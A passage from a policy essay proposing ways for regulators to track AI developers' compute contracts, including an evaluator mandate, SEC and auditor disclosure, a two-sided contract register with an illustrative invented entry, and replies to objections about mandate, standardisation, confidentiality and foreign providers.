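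In an earlier essay, Amodei described the evaluators' job as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess models and how companies train them. The Indian Express' account of the plan, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, does not mention compute contracts. Evaluators might still learn a lot about future capacity, because the staff who plan a training run need to know which chips they will have. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

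The main bill on frontier AI has a similar focus. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

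Congress could also subpoena individual contracts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into AI companies, chips and data centres. But a committee needs to know which contract to ask for, so subpoenas are a poor way to find one that nobody suspects.

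### What each method would need

Better disclosure would need the fewest new institutions. The SEC could restore its table of contractual obligations and require companies to separate firm payments from those they could cancel. This would give financial supervisors much of the information they need about listed companies. For AI oversight, developers would also have to disclose the capacity they had ordered, by chip type and delivery date. The SEC might struggle to justify that requirement as investor protection, so Congress would probably have to impose it.

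A new law could also cover developers that publish no accounts. Anthropic has proposed safety rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Congress could use the same thresholds to decide which developers must report contracts, although Anthropic did not propose them for that purpose.

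An examiner needs the right to enter a company and choose which records to read. Amodei's evaluators could do this job if their mandate included contracts. They could then compare engineers' plans with the company's list of signed contracts. If engineers expect to use 200,000 chips in 2028 and the listed contracts provide only 150,000, the company either is still negotiating for the rest or has left a contract off the list.

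The evaluators would need colleagues who can read a lease or trace a deposit. They would also need to choose which records to examine, rather than rely on reports the developer gives them, as JPMorgan's resident examiners did with the bank's reports. At a listed developer, they would learn of unannounced deals that could move share prices, so they would have to keep the deals secret and refrain from trading shares.

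Confirmation would probably be the quickest method to introduce, because auditors already send confirmation letters. The PCAOB could require them to confirm large purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced. The seven largest suppliers named in Anthropic's filings account for up to $644 billion, or about 71% of its $900.9 billion total, so a few letters could cover most of the total. An auditor could ask each supplier about capacity, delivery dates, exit rights and side agreements. But an AI agency couldn't normally read the replies, so it would need the power to send its own letters. Letters to known suppliers also wouldn't reveal contracts with unknown ones.

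A two-sided register would need a legal duty on both parties, a definition of a reportable compute contract, and staff to investigate differences. The EU's trade repositories took more than a decade to pair about 90% of reports, but they handle tens of millions of positions. Suppose 20 AI developers each have 50 large contracts. With both parties reporting, the register would receive 2,000 reports, and if 90% of them paired, 200 would be left unpaired. Five analysts who each resolved one report a day would need eight weeks. A contract that one side deliberately left out would be much easier to find among these 200 than among the EU's millions of unpaired reports.

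Physical checks would need a site and a delivery date for each contract. Inspectors could then visit the site when the chips were due and count them, but they could not check the contract's price or find a letter that lets the customer cancel.

People inside the companies are a better source of information about side agreements. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple, but are unsure how well either would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Baker and colleagues were writing about hidden computing, and a side agreement may be harder to expose because it might involve only two executives and a lawyer.

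### An illustrative register entry

The example entry below uses invented parties and figures. Its fields for parties, parents, end users, product, quantity, computing power and date come from BIS's monthly reports. The other fields are new and address problems in the earlier cases, such as exposures that nobody totaled.

| Field | Example | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Contract code | One code, shared by both parties | Both purposes |
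| Buyer and ultimate parent | Developer A, owned by Group A | Both |
| Supplier and ultimate parent | Cloud company B, owned by Group B | Both |
| End user, if not the buyer | None | AI oversight |
| Type of contract | Take-or-pay | Financial stability |
| Date signed | 1 March 2027 | Both |
| Payments due | $2 billion a year, 2028 to 2032 | Financial stability |
| Chips and delivery date | 91,000 chips equal to H100s, on 1 January 2028 | AI oversight |
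| Total computing power | About 1.5 billion TPP | AI oversight |
| Site | Campus C, about 130 megawatts | AI oversight |
| Exit rights | Buyer may leave if delivery is over 180 days late, and otherwise owes the full amount | Both |
| Options | Buyer may add two years for $4 billion | Both |
| Guarantees | Chipmaker D covers up to $3 billion of the supplier's loan | Financial stability |
| Linked contracts | Code for the supplier's $6 billion chip order | Both |
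| Financial ties | Group B owns 4% of Developer A | Both |
| Other agreements | Both parties declare that nothing else changes these terms | Both |

Each party would file the entry separately. Suppose the developer reports all 91,000 chips for January 2028, while the cloud company reports 60,000 for that month and 31,000 for January 2029. If both report the same payments, a register of debts alone would show no mismatch, but an AI agency that compared the delivery dates would find one.

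The code for linked contracts would show a supervisor that the developer's $10 billion is meant to pay for the cloud company's $6 billion chip order, so the supervisor could avoid counting the same money twice.

Two companies could still agree to lie in the declaration about other agreements. But a secret side letter would make the declaration a false statement to the government, and a lawyer asked to draft the letter would have a stronger reason to refuse.

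Some contracts would fit the form badly. AMD's contract with Anthropic has no fixed sum, so the parties would have to report a price formula and a range. A cloud company may not know which data centre it will use, so it could leave the site blank until delivery. The parties would also have to report changes promptly. The maximum value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX roughly tripled within months, and an annual report could have missed this for most of a year.

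### Objections and replies

#### No supervisor has the mandate

Bank supervisors oversee lenders, the SEC protects investors, and BIS controls exports. None of them is responsible for recording compute contracts, and stretching an existing power to cover these contracts can cause legal problems. WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the authority to issue all of its November rule, because BIS previously advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its powers but that Congress has not passed.

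Congress could create a mandate, but a voluntary pilot could begin sooner. The Office of Financial Research started with nine volunteers before it made repo reporting compulsory, although it already had the legal power to require it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a watchdog for AI models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The proposed watchdog would vet models, so contracts would be an extra task.

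#### The contracts are not standardised

One developer may lease chips from a special-purpose vehicle, rent a building from a landlord and buy computing by the hour from a cloud company. Lawyers negotiate each deal separately, so two clauses with the same title may have different effects.

A register can cover contracts with different terms if it records the same few comparable facts about each one. In 1980, US banks' registers of privately negotiated forward contracts recorded little more than the type, amount, maturity and price. Analysts would also have to read unusual compute contracts in full, because Enron's prepaid commodity trades showed that several contracts can together form a disguised loan even when each is described accurately. Large compute contracts are few enough to make this feasible.

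#### The terms are commercially sensitive

A cloud company that saw its rivals' prices might raise its own. A developer that knew when a competitor's chips would arrive could time a product launch to get ahead. The list of sites would also interest spies and saboteurs.

The parties could report confidentially, as developers would under the FRONTIER Act, and the agency could publish only totals. Bank supervisors would see the payment fields, and an AI agency would see the capacity fields. Fist and colleagues argue that commercial concerns about disclosing the automation of AI research are manageable and that the public interest outweighs them. Their argument is weaker for contract prices, which the public has less need to know, but a confidential register would not publish prices. Confidential data could still be stolen, so the agency would need strong security before it collected the locations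 of every large cluster.

#### Affiliates and foreign providers fall outside

A developer could sign through a subsidiary in another country, or rent from a foreign company with no duty to report. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia after the US restricted chip sales to China suggests that business moves to places the rules don't cover.

The November rule is a partial answer because it requires exporters to check ultimate parent companies and applies to US-controlled chips wherever they are. It also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US could similarly make contract reporting a condition of buying advanced chips. A foreign data centre could still refuse to report, but it would risk losing its chip supply. Baker and colleagues note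 that an agreement on AI could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

This would work only as long as foreign providers needed American technology. A provider that filled its data centre with Huawei chips could ignore the condition, and its customers could too unless their own government made them report.

#### Suppliers are also investors

Circular financing gives some suppliers a reason to confirm a customer's misleading account of an order.

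The danger depends on how much the supplier has at stake. Barr noted that the large companies' investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups are a small share of their balance sheets but critical to the recipients. A large cloud company may therefore have little reason to risk prosecution for one customer, while a small supplier that gets most of its income from one developer may have much more reason to do so. The register could record these ties so analysts know which suppliers' reports to check against evidence from outsiders.

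#### Disclosure to investors may be enough

Investors can already reproduce the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion estimate from public filings. Barr also said he was less concerned about direct losses, because debt still funds only a limited part of the boom. A new register would cost money, and the companies with the largest commitments are among the most closely studied in the world.

The objection is fairly convincing for listed companies' debts, but weaker for private developers and for the contracts behind private loans. In late November the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Even so, if financial stability were the only purpose, a better SEC table and fuller data from lenders would probably be enough, and a register might not be worth its cost.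 But an AI agency would still not know how many chips each developer had ordered or when they were due, which investors often don't need to know.
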